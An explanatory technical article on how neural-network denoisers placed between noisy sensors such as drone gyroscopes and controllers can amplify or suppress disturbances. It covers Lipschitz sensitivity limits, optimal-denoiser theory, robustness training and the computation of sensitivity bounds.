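# Denoising networks for noisy sensors in safety-critical control: how they amplify or suppress disturbances, and what can be guaranteed

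## What does a denoising network do between a sensor and a controller?

A denoising network is a neural network that takes a noisy signal and estimates the clean one. Familiar examples clean up photographs and speech recordings for people to look at or listen to. Researchers have also trained such networks for sensors used to control machines, such as drone gyroscopes. In these systems, the controller uses the network's estimate to command the motors, so an error in the estimate changes how the machine moves and what the sensor measures next.

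Good average performance does not show that such an arrangement is safe, because a network may remove most of the noise nearly all the time and still return a badly wrong value when a particular small disturbance reaches its input. Designers can guard against this by building the network with a known limit on its sensitivity (how much its output changes for a given change in its input). It is harder to say how much this limit helps in a control system, partly because researchers have tested most robust denoisers on audio or images, while most proofs about complete control loops concern networks that act as the controller or estimate the machine's position and speed.

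### One trip around the loop

When a gust tips a hovering quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the drone starts to rotate. Its gyroscope outputs a reading of the rotation rate, equal to the true rate plus some error. The denoiser takes this reading, usually together with a stretch of earlier ones, and estimates the true rate. The controller compares the estimate with the desired rate and computes a command. The actuators, here motors with propellers, turn the command into torque. The torque changes the rotation of the plant, as control engineers call the machine itself, and the gyroscope takes its next reading.

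In symbols, with t counting time steps:

- plant and actuators: x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))
- sensor: y(t) = h(x(t), n(t))
- denoiser: ŝ(t) = D(y(t), y(t−1), …)
- controller: u(t) = K(ŝ(t))

Here x is the state of the plant, u is the command, w is an outside disturbance such as wind, and n is the sensor noise. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) writes its loop in almost the same way, but its network is a state estimator. The estimator takes a small camera image of a runway and returns the position and heading of a taxiing aircraft, whereas a denoiser returns the same kind of signal it receives.

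Every step in this loop takes time. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (Aantjes, Blaha and colleagues, 2026) reports measured time constants of 17.0 and 32.7 milliseconds for the motors of two small quadrotors. The time constant is how long a motor takes to get a little under two thirds of the way to a new speed. Any filter between the sensor and the controller adds more delay, and a correction that arrives late enough pushes a swinging machine further in the direction it is already going.

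### What a classical filter does there, and why engineers try networks

Brossard, Bonnabel and Barrau (2020), in *Denoising IMU Gyroscopes with Deep Learning for Open-Loop Attitude Estimation*, give the usual model of a cheap gyroscope. Slightly simplified, it is

reading = C × (true rate) + b + η

where C is a matrix that accounts for misaligned axes and wrong scale factors, b is a bias, an offset that wanders slowly with temperature and mechanical stress, and η is random noise. A computer that wants the orientation of the vehicle has to add up the rates over time, and it adds up the errors along with them. With raw readings the orientation drifts off within seconds.

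The standard remedy for η is a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and damps fast ones. The simplest kind computes

new output = (old output + c × new reading) / (1 + c)

where c is the sampling interval times the cut-off frequency. (*Longitudinal dynamic modelling and control for a quad-tilt rotor UAV*, a 2024 paper discussed below, prints the formula without the sampling interval in one place.) With c = 0.25 the output is 80% old output and 20% new reading. A single false reading that is 10 degrees per second too high then raises the output by 2 degrees per second, and the error fades over the following steps. A genuine sudden turn enters the output just as reluctantly. This is why *Longitudinal dynamic modelling and control for a quad-tilt rotor UAV* (2024), which puts such a filter into an aircraft's control loop, warns that too strict a cut-off delays the signal and that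 the delay can end in instability.

Lowering the cut-off of a gyroscope's low-pass filter removes more noise but adds delay. *MC Filter Tuning & Control Latency*, a guide to the widely used drone autopilot PX4, puts the delay at about 8 milliseconds for a 30 Hz cut-off, 3.8 for 60 Hz and 1.9 for 120 Hz, and says that even one millisecond can matter. Noise that reaches the motors makes them twitch, shortens the flight and can heat them until they fail. Notch filters, which remove a narrow band around the frequency of the rotors, reduce the need for low-pass filtering. Sometimes less filtering makes flight steadier. *Sim-to-(Multi)-Real* (2019), which tested a neural-network controller on real quadrotors, reports that the drones oscillated much less after the gyroscope's software low-pass filter was removed and the bandwidth of its hardware filter was increased.

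So a denoiser that removed more noise at the same delay would be useful. Pan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give a second reason for using one in *MoE-Gyro*, because classical filters need an accurate description of the noise in advance, and a description that fits one sensor often fails on another. In their test on weak motion signals, the raw readings had a signal-to-noise ratio of 10.18 decibels. A Savitzky–Golay filter, which fits short polynomials to the data, raised it to 12.03, a method that splits the signal into oscillating components raised it to 13.85, and their network raised it to 24.19. The network's result is about ten decibels above that of the splitting method, which means roughly a tenth of the noise power.

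Brossard and colleagues trained a much smaller network, with 77,052 parameters, that corrects each gyroscope reading using the previous 2.24 seconds of data. On recordings from a small drone, the average orientation error was 125 degrees with raw readings, 5.51 degrees with careful calibration and no network, and 2.10 degrees with the network, so calibration accounted for most of the improvement.

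Newer work moves further from filtering. *Overcoming the Intrinsic Performance Limitations of MEMS IMU via Diffusion-Based Generative Learning* (2026) describes its method as synthesising a signal, where others remove noise. It uses a diffusion network, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step, to generate the readings that an expensive sensor would have given, guided by the cheap sensor's readings.

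The drone tests and the *MoE-Gyro* tests both used recordings, so the network's estimates could not affect later readings as they would in a closed loop. *MoE-Gyro* also cuts the signal into segments and reconstructs each as a whole, which suits a recording better than a drone in flight, where milliseconds of delay matter.

### Noise, faults and the worst case

Gyroscope noise on real drones varies with frequency, unlike the white noise that textbooks often assume, which has the same power at every frequency and no correlation between samples. When Aantjes and colleagues recorded two hovering quadrotors, the noise fell with frequency and then rose to a peak at the rate at which the motors spin. Their controller also differentiates the gyroscope signal, which makes the peak more important because differentiation amplifies high-frequency noise more than low-frequency noise.

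When an estimator is in the loop, the noise that reaches the controller depends on the controller itself. *Actuator-Aware Observer Inputs for Cascade ADRC of Quadrotors Under Rotor Lag* (2026) treats the estimator's error as coloured (stronger at some frequencies than others), correlated across the measured signals, and affected by how the vehicle moves. Its design procedure therefore fits a noise model to logs from simulated flights, designs the controller, logs the new design in hover, then refits the model and rechecks the design. A denoising network trained on flights under one controller presumably faces the same difficulty when used with another, though none of the gyroscope studies above tested this.

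Sensor faults differ from noise. A bias can jump, a reading can drop out, or a gyroscope can saturate when the vehicle turns faster than the sensor can measure (*MoE-Gyro* has a separate subnetwork to reconstruct such clipped peaks). Faults can also take forms that nobody anticipated. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to output false spikes, including in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers used a classical algorithm that compared the three units and, if one of the two values it normally averaged deviated strongly, held a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that the algorithm was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The computers commanded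 the nose down, and the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft.

A processing step that worked on nearly all inputs failed when an input happened to have the one pattern it could not handle. There was no neural network on board and no attacker.

A worst-case analysis deliberately looks for such patterns by searching for the perturbation, up to a given size, that changes the output most. Researchers call this search an attack, a term from computer security, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with limited sensitivity, points out that "nothing in what follows requires intent". A limit that holds for the worst perturbation of a given size also holds for every other perturbation of that size, whether it comes from a gust,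 a loose connector or a saboteur. The tutorial concedes that chance rarely produces the worst case unless the perturbation is fairly large. How much weight to give the worst case is therefore a judgement about how serious a rare failure would be.

In closed-loop simulations by Rober and colleagues, perturbing each pixel value of an 8-by-16 image by at most 0.021 was enough to steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway. Their network was a state estimator, not a denoiser, so the result shows that a learned component between sensor and controller can fail this way but is weaker evidence of how often a denoiser would.

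However, such a guarantee covers only perturbations up to a given size. The spikes on the Airbus were large enough to trip a consistency check, so a guarantee about small perturbations would not have covered them.

### Putting a number on sensitivity

The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant. For a denoiser D it is the smallest number L such that, for every signal y and every perturbation d,

||D(y+d) − D(y)|| ≤ L ||d||

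With L = 3, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change the estimate by at most 0.3.

The double bars stand for the size of a signal, most often its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. A sensitivity figure means little unless one knows which measure of size it refers to. Suppose a denoiser works on a window of 448 readings, as the network of Brossard and colleagues does, and each reading is off by 0.01 degrees per second. The whole perturbation then has length 0.01 × √448, or about 0.21. A denoiser with L = 1 cannot increase that length, but it may put all 0.21 into the newest sample, the one the controller is about to use. That sample is then off by 21 times the error of any single reading, even though the denoiser has stayed within its limit.

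L comes from the sensitivities of the network's individual layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix W of learned weights, adds a fixed vector b (also called a "bias", but unrelated to the gyroscope's), and applies an activation function to each resulting number. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Adding b doesn't change the difference between two vectors, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so only W can increase the distance between two inputs. The largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector is its spectral norm, which equals its largest singular value. The layer's sensitivity is therefore at most the spectral norm of W.

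How much a matrix W amplifies a perturbation depends on the perturbation's direction. Suppose W maps (a, b) to (a+b, a+b). It doubles the perturbation (0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.2), but maps (0.1, −0.1), which is just as large, to zero. The spectral norm of W is 2, which is the amplification in the worst direction only. Training adjusts the network's response to directions that occur in the data, which is partly why a network can remove noise well and still amplify other perturbations.

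Limits can also be local or global. Consider a unit that computes ReLU(5y − 10). Near y = 1, its output stays at zero under small perturbations, so its local Lipschitz constant there is 0. Above y = 2 it multiplies every change by five, so its global Lipschitz constant is 5. Local limits are tighter and often more informative about normal operation, but a global limit also holds for readings that were never recorded, which is useful when the sensor may break.

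A function with a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1 is nonexpansive, meaning it never amplifies a perturbation. If L is strictly below 1, the function is contractive and shrinks every perturbation. A contractive denoiser also shrinks the difference between any two clean signals, so it must distort at least one of them. With L = 0.9, for example, steady turns at 10 and 20 degrees per second come out at most 9 degrees per second apart. At the extreme, a denoiser that always outputs zero has L = 0 and is unaffected by any perturbation, but it is useless because it also removes the signal.

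### Three properties under two names

Though absurd, the always-zero denoiser shows why the words "stable" and "robust" need care in this field. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 defines stability as the ability of an AI system to keep its output unchanged under specified perturbations of the input. The always-zero denoiser is perfectly stable by that definition. But in a quadrotor, the controller would receive "no rotation" while the machine tipped over, and a control engineer would call that unstable. The companion standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), at least lists stability and sensitivity as separate properties.

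The gyroscope studies measured accuracy under noise, which is how close the estimate comes to the true value, on average, over recorded data. Measuring it requires a reference signal, and the result holds for the noise in the recordings.

Low sensitivity is a property of the network alone, and one can often prove it without any data. Such a proof, called a certificate, guarantees that no perturbation below a stated size can change the output by more than a stated amount. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate for a classifier shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A network that is confidently wrong about an input stays confidently wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. They also distinguish robustness from certifiability, since there may be no way to prove that a very robust network is robust.

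Closed-loop stability is a property of the whole loop. It means that the plant, sensor, denoiser and controller together return to the desired state or stay near it. Lan (2023) explains in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems* that a neural component's errors are a concern because they travel around the loop and accumulate. His own systems use networks as plant models or controllers, and he addresses the problem with an observer that computes upper and lower bounds on the state while the system runs. The observer may also help detect a faulty sensor.

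Low sensitivity alone does not guarantee closed-loop stability. A denoiser that returns every reading unchanged but 50 milliseconds late is nonexpansive, because the delay never enlarges the difference between two signals. On a racing drone, whose pilot tunes the filters to save single milliseconds, it could well cause a crash. On a slow machine with a cautious controller, the same delay might have no noticeable effect, and the same might be true of a denoiser with L = 3.

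## Why can a network trained to remove noise enlarge a small disturbance?

Some denoisers cannot enlarge a disturbance at all. One is the Wiener filter, the standard linear method for cleaning a noisy recording. It splits the recording into frequencies and multiplies each by a gain g. If the signal has power S at some frequency and the noise has power N, the filter loses a share 1 − g of the signal and lets through a share g of the noise. The mean squared error at that frequency is

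(1 − g)² S + g² N

which is smallest at g = S/(S+N). Where the signal is nine times as strong as the noise, the gain is 0.9, and where they are equally strong it is 0.5. It never exceeds 1. The energy of a perturbation is the sum of its energies at the separate frequencies, so a filter that enlarges none of them can't enlarge the whole. The Wiener filter is therefore nonexpansive for every signal and every noise.

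The argument assumes that the filter can use the whole recording, including readings from after the moment it is estimating. A filter in a control loop has only past readings, and if it extrapolates to make up for a delay, it can amplify a disturbance even though it is linear. The simplest extrapolation continues the straight line through the last two readings, so it predicts that the next value is 2y(t) − y(t−1). If the last reading is 0.1 too high and the one before it is 0.1 too low, the prediction is 0.3 too high.

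Denoising networks are nonlinear, and for many signals even the best possible nonlinear denoiser amplifies disturbances. Training also contributes to the amplification.

### The best estimate for a signal with two values

Take a sensor that reports whether a valve is open (+1) or closed (−1), each half of the time, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s added to the reading y. The ratio of the two bell curves gives the odds of "open" against "closed" as e^(2y/s²) to 1. Averaging +1 and −1 with these odds gives the estimate with the least mean squared error, which Dytso, Poor and Shamai (2021), in *A General Derivative Identity for the Conditional Mean Estimator in Gaussian Noise*, use as an example:

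D(y) = tanh(y/s²)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1 and has slope 1 at zero, so the slope of D at y = 0 is 1/s². This slope is 4 for s = 0.5 and 100 for s = 0.1, so the denoiser needs to be steeper when the sensor is less noisy. With s = 0.1, readings of −0.01 and +0.01 produce estimates of −0.76 and +0.76, so a difference of 0.02 grows 76-fold.

The curve is almost flat near the two clean values. With s = 0.5, the slope at y = 1 is about 0.005, so ordinary noise nearly disappears there. The denoiser removes noise around the values it expects by making almost all of the change in its output happen in the gap between them.

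If the valve sticks halfway, the true value is 0 and the readings scatter around the steepest part of the curve. With s = 0.1, the estimate then jumps at random between values close to +1 and values close to −1. The formula is optimal under the assumption that the valve is never half open, which is false here.

### Sensitivity is leftover uncertainty

The valve is a special case of a general rule. Let p(y) be the probability density of the readings, each of which is a clean value x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Differentiating the bell curve of the noise with respect to y multiplies it by (x − y)/σ². Averaging over all clean values then gives

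p′(y)/p(y) = (E[x|y] − y)/σ²

where E[x|y] is the mean of the clean values that could have produced the reading y, weighted by their probability. This mean is the estimate with the least mean squared error, so

D(y) = y + σ² · (d/dy) log p(y)

Statisticians call this Tweedie's formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the estimate as an average over all plausible clean signals, obtained by shifting the reading slightly in the direction where readings become more common.

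Differentiating the weighted average E[x|y] itself, with the quotient rule, gives the slope:

D′(y) = (E[x²|y] − E[x|y]²)/σ² = Var(x|y)/σ²

For a signal with many samples, the slope becomes the Jacobian, the matrix that lists how much each output sample changes with each input sample. Dytso and colleagues give the corresponding identity: the Jacobian of the optimal denoiser is the covariance matrix of the clean signal, given the reading, divided by the noise variance. (This holds for noise of equal strength in every sample. For other Gaussian noise one multiplies by the inverse of the noise covariance.)

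So the optimal denoiser amplifies small disturbances wherever the variance of the signal given the reading exceeds the noise variance. At y = 0 the valve is equally likely to be open or closed, so the signal's remaining variance is 1. With s = 0.5 the noise variance is 0.25, so the slope is 1/0.25 = 4.

After a single reading, the remaining uncertainty Var(x|y) can exceed the noise variance σ², but its average over all readings cannot. That average is the mean squared error of the optimal denoiser, which is at most σ² because returning the raw reading already achieves σ². The average slope is therefore at most 1. For the valve with s = 0.5, it is about 0.27, although the peak is 4.

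This is why tests with random noise seldom reveal the problem. With s = 0.5, the slope exceeds 1 for readings between −0.33 and 0.33, and about 9% of readings fall there. With s = 0.1, the peak slope is 25 times higher, but the slope exceeds 1 only for readings within 0.03 of zero. Fewer than one reading in 10²¹ falls in that range, so random tests will almost certainly miss it. A fault can produce such readings far more often, because it need not follow the noise distribution.

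With a longer window, a denoiser can suppress independent noise better but amplify some disturbances more. As an artificial example, suppose a gyroscope denoiser works on 448 readings at a time, and the drone is either still or turning steadily at a rate equal to the noise standard deviation σ. One reading is barely enough to tell these motions apart, but 448 readings separate them almost perfectly. If a and b are the two clean signals, the identity gives a gain halfway between them of ||a − b||²/(4σ²), which here is 448/4, or 112. Independent noise would practically never push a whole window halfway from one motion to the other, but a constant bias of σ/2 would, and a drifting bias is a common fault in cheap gyroscopes.

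In *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising*, Manor and Michaeli (2023) use the identity to infer uncertainty from gain. They perturb the input of a trained image denoiser and use the changes in its output to find the directions in which the restored image is most uncertain. A high local gain might similarly warn that a sensor reading is ambiguous. However, the identity holds exactly only for the ideal denoiser, and a trained network may have high gain for other reasons or low gain where the reading is ambiguous.

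There is some evidence that better networks are more sensitive to small disturbances. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) compared three networks that generate images by repeated denoising, all trained on the same image collection. It estimated each network's ten largest gains around noisy versions of 100 images at every noise level. The networks that generated better images had larger gains, but their average denoising errors did not reliably distinguish them. This ranking may not hold for networks that denoise gyroscope signals, but it shows that networks with very similar average errors can differ in sensitivity.

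### Signals for which the optimum never amplifies

Differentiating Tweedie's formula directly gives a second expression for the slope:

D′(y) = 1 + σ² · (d²/dy²) log p(y)

The slope never exceeds 1 if log p(y) never curves upwards. This holds if the density of the clean signal is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, because adding Gaussian noise preserves that property. Gaussian densities and uniform densities on an interval are log-concave. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) states the matrix version of the formula, from which it follows that the optimal denoiser for signals with many samples is also nonexpansive if the prior density is log-concave.

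*DAIF* (2026), a paper on combining different kinds of data, uses a stronger tool, the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, which limits the variance of a density whose logarithm curves downwards at some minimum rate. For a Gaussian signal of variance 1, it limits the slope to 1/(1+σ²), the gain of the Wiener filter. *DAIF* also treats signals that fall into several Gaussian clusters. The leftover uncertainty is the uncertainty within a cluster plus the uncertainty about which cluster the signal came from. The first part behaves as in the Wiener filter, and only the second can cause amplification.

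The best denoiser can amplify disturbances even when the density has only one peak. For example, a hovering drone might be perfectly still 90% of the time and otherwise turn at rates with a standard deviation ten times that of the gyroscope noise. Small readings are almost certainly noise, so the denoiser returns nearly zero, while large readings are almost certainly motion, so it returns them nearly unchanged. In between, its output must rise faster than the reading, and at readings about 3.2 times the noise standard deviation its slope is almost 3. Much sensor data seems to be like this, mostly quiet with occasional sharp movements, so one shouldn't assume log-concavity without checking.

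If we know only that the clean signal has length at most M, the optimal denoiser's Lipschitz constant is at most M²/σ², where σ is the noise level in each sample (Wolf, Fadili and colleagues, 2026, *Physics Matters in PnP*). The valve reaches this bound exactly. But the bound drops to 1 only when the noise in each sample is as large as the entire signal, so it rarely rules out amplification.

### What a limit on the slope costs

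A designer who forbids amplification gives up some accuracy. For the valve with s = 0.5, one can work out how much.

| Denoiser | Steepest slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| raw reading, y | 1 | 0.25 |
| best linear filter, 0.8y | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| y, clipped at ±1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2y, clipped at ±1 | 2 | 0.074 |
| optimum, tanh(4y) | 4 | 0.069 |

Clipping halves the error of the raw reading because it removes all the noise that points away from zero and none that points towards it. Hardly any function with a slope of at most 1 can do better, because tanh(4y) lies above the line y for almost all y between 0 and 1, and such a function can get no closer to tanh(4y) there than the line does.

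Limiting the slope to 1 nearly doubles the error. A limit of 2 barely increases it, which suggests that much of the optimum's steepness does little to reduce the error. The increase also depends on the noise. With s = 0.1, the clipped line has an error of 0.005, which is small in absolute terms, but the optimum's error is practically zero.

A limit strictly below 1 has the further cost, already mentioned, of distorting some clean signals. The triangle inequality gives the minimum size of the distortion. If a denoiser returns two clean signals a and b with an error of at most δ each, then

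L ≥ 1 − 2δ/||a − b||

A denoiser that leaves both signals unchanged (δ = 0) therefore has L ≥ 1. With L = 0.9, at least one of two clean signals at distance 1 must come out wrong by 0.05 or more, even without noise. Shukla and Nair (2026), in *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration*, accept this error in an image denoiser. They report that their denoiser narrows the quality gap to the best unconstrained networks but doesn't close it.

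### Average error and worst-case error

A steep slope is not yet a large error. The two measures that matter here both concern the distance from the true signal. The average error is the mean squared error over signals and noise. The worst-case error, in the definition of Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel (2023), in *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering*, adds an opponent who sees each noisy reading and may change it by up to ε:

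average of max ||D(y + e) − x||², over all e with ||e|| ≤ ε

For the valve, the opponent's best move is to push the reading towards the wrong value by the full ε. With s = 0.5, the errors are as follows.

| ε | Optimum, tanh(4y) | y, clipped at ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The steep denoiser is better against small perturbations, even in the worst case, because its flat parts absorb them. It loses once the perturbation exceeds the noise standard deviation and starts to carry typical readings into the steep part. Whether a limit on sensitivity reduces the worst error thus depends on the size of the perturbations one fears. (A controller may also dislike sudden jumps for their own sake, which neither measure counts.)

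For linear denoisers Krainovic and colleagues found the exact optimum. They consider a Gaussian signal of energy S whose many components lie in a known subspace, with noise energy N inside that subspace. The best denoiser discards everything outside the subspace and multiplies the rest by

α = (S − ε√(SN)/√(S + N − ε²))/(S + N)

When ε = 0, α is the Wiener gain S/(S+N). As ε grows, α shrinks, and once ε² reaches S the best estimate is zero, because the opponent can then cancel the signal altogether. With S = 1, N = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, α falls from the Wiener value of 0.8 to 0.6. This lowers the worst-case error from about 0.72 to 0.64 but raises the average error from 0.20 to 0.25.

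### When the sensor loses information

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks that reconstruct magnetic resonance (MRI) or computed tomography (CT) scans from fewer measurements than the image has pixels. They searched for the small changes that would alter the reconstruction most. Changes barely visible in the original image produced severe artefacts in several of the networks, and the smallest changes produced false details that a doctor might well have mistaken for anatomy.

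The six networks failed in different ways. One, Deep MRI, was very sensitive to tiny perturbations but accurately reproduced letters and card symbols added to the image, although its training data contained none. Another, trained only on pictures of ellipses, erased such symbols completely. When given more measurements than in training, some networks got worse, and only Deep MRI improved as a conventional method would.

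Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, explain why this happens. Let A be the operation that turns an image x into measurements Ax, and suppose that two images x and x′ are far apart but have measurements that differ by at most η. If a network Ψ recovers both images to within η, then it must turn a tiny difference in its input into a large one in its output. Around Ax, for changes of size η, its sensitivity is at least

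(||x − x′|| − 2η)/η

In one example, x′ is x plus a small tumour of size 0.4, but the measurements of the two images differ by only 0.0056. A network that recovered both images accurately would have a sensitivity of at least 70. This is true for any architecture, even if the network's output agrees perfectly with the measurements, because the two images produce nearly the same measurements.

For pure denoising, A leaves the signal unchanged, so two signals that are far apart have measurements that are equally far apart. The theorem then does not imply any amplification, and the argument reduces to the inequality L ≥ 1 − 2δ/||a − b|| above. The medical results are therefore a poor guide to how much a denoiser must amplify disturbances, but they become relevant when the sensor discards information. A saturated gyroscope returns the same reading for every rate above its limit, so a network that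 reconstructs the clipped peaks, like the one in *MoE-Gyro*, has to estimate them from the surrounding readings. If two manoeuvres differ mainly above the limit, the network cannot recover both accurately without being sensitive to small changes in those readings.

Gottschling and colleagues also argue that random noise can cause such failures. The harmful perturbations fill small balls in the space of measurements, so the probability of hitting them is above zero. They added 100 random noise patterns to an image and picked the one with the worst result by eye. With that pattern, the Deep MRI network added a false dark area. But the theorem alone doesn't establish how large the probability is, and for the valve with s = 0.1 it was above zero but negligible.

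Researchers disagree about whether learned methods are more sensitive to small disturbances than classical ones. Antun and colleagues present classical methods based on sparsity (the assumption that a few components describe most of the image) as stable. Krainovic and colleagues, reviewing later experiments, write that classical methods are similarly sensitive to worst-case perturbations. The test Antun and colleagues used may explain part of the disagreement. They searched for perturbations that disrupted the network and then gave the same perturbations to the classical method, whose own worst case could be quite different.

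### What training adds

Training makes the network more sensitive than the optimal denoiser needs to be, partly because it does not constrain the network's response to disturbances in directions that never occur in the data.

Suppose two identical sensors measure the same quantity, and their readings y₁ and y₂ always agree in the training data. A linear denoiser computes w₁y₁ + w₂y₂, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, including 0.5 and 0.5 or 5 and −4. If one sensor then reads 0.1 too high and the other 0.1 too low, the weights 0.5 and 0.5 still give the right value, but 5 and −4 give an error of 0.9. Gradient descent, the usual training method, would not correct this, because it changes the weights only along directions that occur in the data, so the difference between the two weights keeps its initial value.

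Noise in the training data removes this freedom. If each sensor has independent noise of variance σ², the noise in the estimate has variance (w₁² + w₂²)σ², which is 0.5σ² for the first pair of weights and 41σ² for the second. Training therefore pushes the weights strongly toward the first pair. This protects only against the kinds of noise in the training data, so a network trained on only one vibration frequency may greatly amplify another.

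The amplification caused by large weights can also compound across the layers of a deep network. Ten layers that each enlarge a perturbation in some direction by a factor of 1.5 can together enlarge it almost 58 times, if each layer's output points in the direction that the next layer enlarges most. Ordinary training doesn't constrain these factors or their alignment.

A denoiser can also perform poorly when the noise differs in level or kind from the noise it was fitted to. For the valve with s = 0.1, the fitted denoiser is tanh(100y). If the noise rises to s = 0.5, its mean squared error is 0.09, about a third above the minimum of 0.069. The gentler tanh(4y), fitted to s = 0.5, makes practically no error at s = 0.1. Image denoisers can be similarly fragile. Shukla and Nair show example images on which Restormer, a strong unconstrained denoiser, loses quality after mild JPEG compression,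 and on which another, DnCNN, does worse when the colour channels have a lower resolution.

Unfamiliar input can also make a network remove real features. When Gottschling and colleagues gave a network trained on ellipses an image that also contained a bird, the network erased the bird and even distorted a nearby ellipse. For a controller, suppressing a rare but real movement could be as dangerous as adding a false one.

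### Training with added noise

Since too much noise in training does less harm than too little, an obvious remedy is to add more. In what Krainovic and colleagues call jittering, the network is given the noisy signal plus fresh Gaussian noise and trained to return the clean signal.

For the valve, adding extra noise of standard deviation 0.3 to the original s = 0.1 raises the total variance from 0.01 to 0.1, so the best function becomes tanh(10y). The peak slope falls from 100 to 10, while the error at the original noise level stays practically zero.

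In the linear setting above, Krainovic and colleagues prove that jittering with the right amount of noise produces the denoiser with the least worst-case error. For S = 1, N = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, that amount has an energy of about 0.42 within the signal subspace, which is more than the original noise. Adding less leaves the denoiser too sensitive to disturbances, while adding more makes it remove too much of the signal.

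The experiments with nonlinear networks used a U-net, a common image-processing network, with 120,000 parameters for photographs and a larger one for MRI. They compared jittering with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which searches for a harmful perturbation at each step and trains the network to withstand it. For removing Gaussian noise from photographs, the ordinary network was already fairly robust. Jittering made it about as robust as adversarial training did, with a lower average error and about as much computation as ordinary training. Ordinary networks were much more sensitive when sharpening blurred photographs or reconstructing MRI images from incomplete measurements. Jittering helped there too, but adversarial training did better. Strong jittering also tended to make the images smoother, which in a sensor signal would presumably mean a blunted response to sudden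 movements.

Jittering gives no guarantee for a nonlinear network. Graikos and colleagues show that, to first order, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, averaged over the training inputs. The sum combines the gain in all directions, and the average gives little weight to rare readings. A network can therefore keep the penalty low and still have a very large gain in one direction at a reading that almost never occurs in training.

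## How is an upper limit on a network's sensitivity computed?

Jittering lowers a network's gain on average, but a controller that has to keep working when a sensor breaks needs a limit on gain that holds for every input. The exact Lipschitz constant would be ideal, but nobody can compute it for most networks of useful size. Engineers instead compute a Lipschitz bound, a number they can prove is at least as large as the constant. A bound that is too high is still a valid guarantee, but it may be useless. If a denoiser's true constant is 1 and its bound is 1,000, the designer can't use the bound to distinguish the denoiser from a dangerous network.

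### Why the exact constant is out of reach

A neuron is one of the numbers that a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) computes. A ReLU neuron is off when it returns zero and on otherwise. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network multiplies any change in its input by a fixed matrix, and its sensitivity is the spectral norm of that matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all on/off patterns that inputs can produce.

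Finding the largest is hard even with a single hidden layer. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove this with networks that amount to

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x) + … + ReLU(wₙ·x)

The slope of f at x is the sum of the vectors w whose neurons are on. If the vectors are linearly independent, every on/off pattern occurs for some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector obtained by summing a subset of the w's. Whether adding a vector makes the sum longer depends on which others are included. With 60 neurons there are 2⁶⁰ possible subsets, more than 10¹⁸. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a method that was fast on every such network would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems for which no one has found any.

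The problem is easier when the network has few inputs. One hidden layer of 100 neurons divides a three-dimensional input space into at most 166,751 regions, and a computer can check them one by one. So one could compute the exact constant of a denoiser that reads only the latest value from each of a gyroscope's three axes. With 100 or more inputs, the same layer can create as many as 2¹⁰⁰ regions. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method does fundamentally better than going through the regions.

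Even approximating the constant to within a fixed factor, however large, is NP-hard once the network has two hidden layers. Froese and colleagues take this result from earlier work and strengthen it. Unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly, every upper bound that can be computed quickly must be far too high for some networks.

### Multiplying the layers

The simplest bound multiplies the spectral norms of the m weight matrices:

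L ≤ ||W₁|| · ||W₂|| · … · ||Wₘ||

The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity, because each layer enlarges a perturbation by at most its spectral norm. The usual way to compute the spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix W is the power method. It starts with any vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show how to use the software that computes gradients in training to do this for convolutional layers, whose matrices are often too large to write out. The power method approaches the norm from below, so its estimate needs an added margin to serve as an upper limit.

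Two common designs make it hard to compute a useful upper limit. Brau and colleagues note that networks built from standard layers have a finite Lipschitz constant, but they exclude standard attention layers, the main component of transformer networks. The other design, used in many image denoisers, estimates the noise and subtracts it from the input, D(y) = y − R(y). The layer-by-layer rule then gives 1 plus the bound for R, because it must allow for the two terms changing in opposite directions. If R(y) = 0.5y, the denoiser halves every perturbation, but the rule gives 1.5. Unless R is constant, the rule cannot prove that such a denoiser is nonexpansive.

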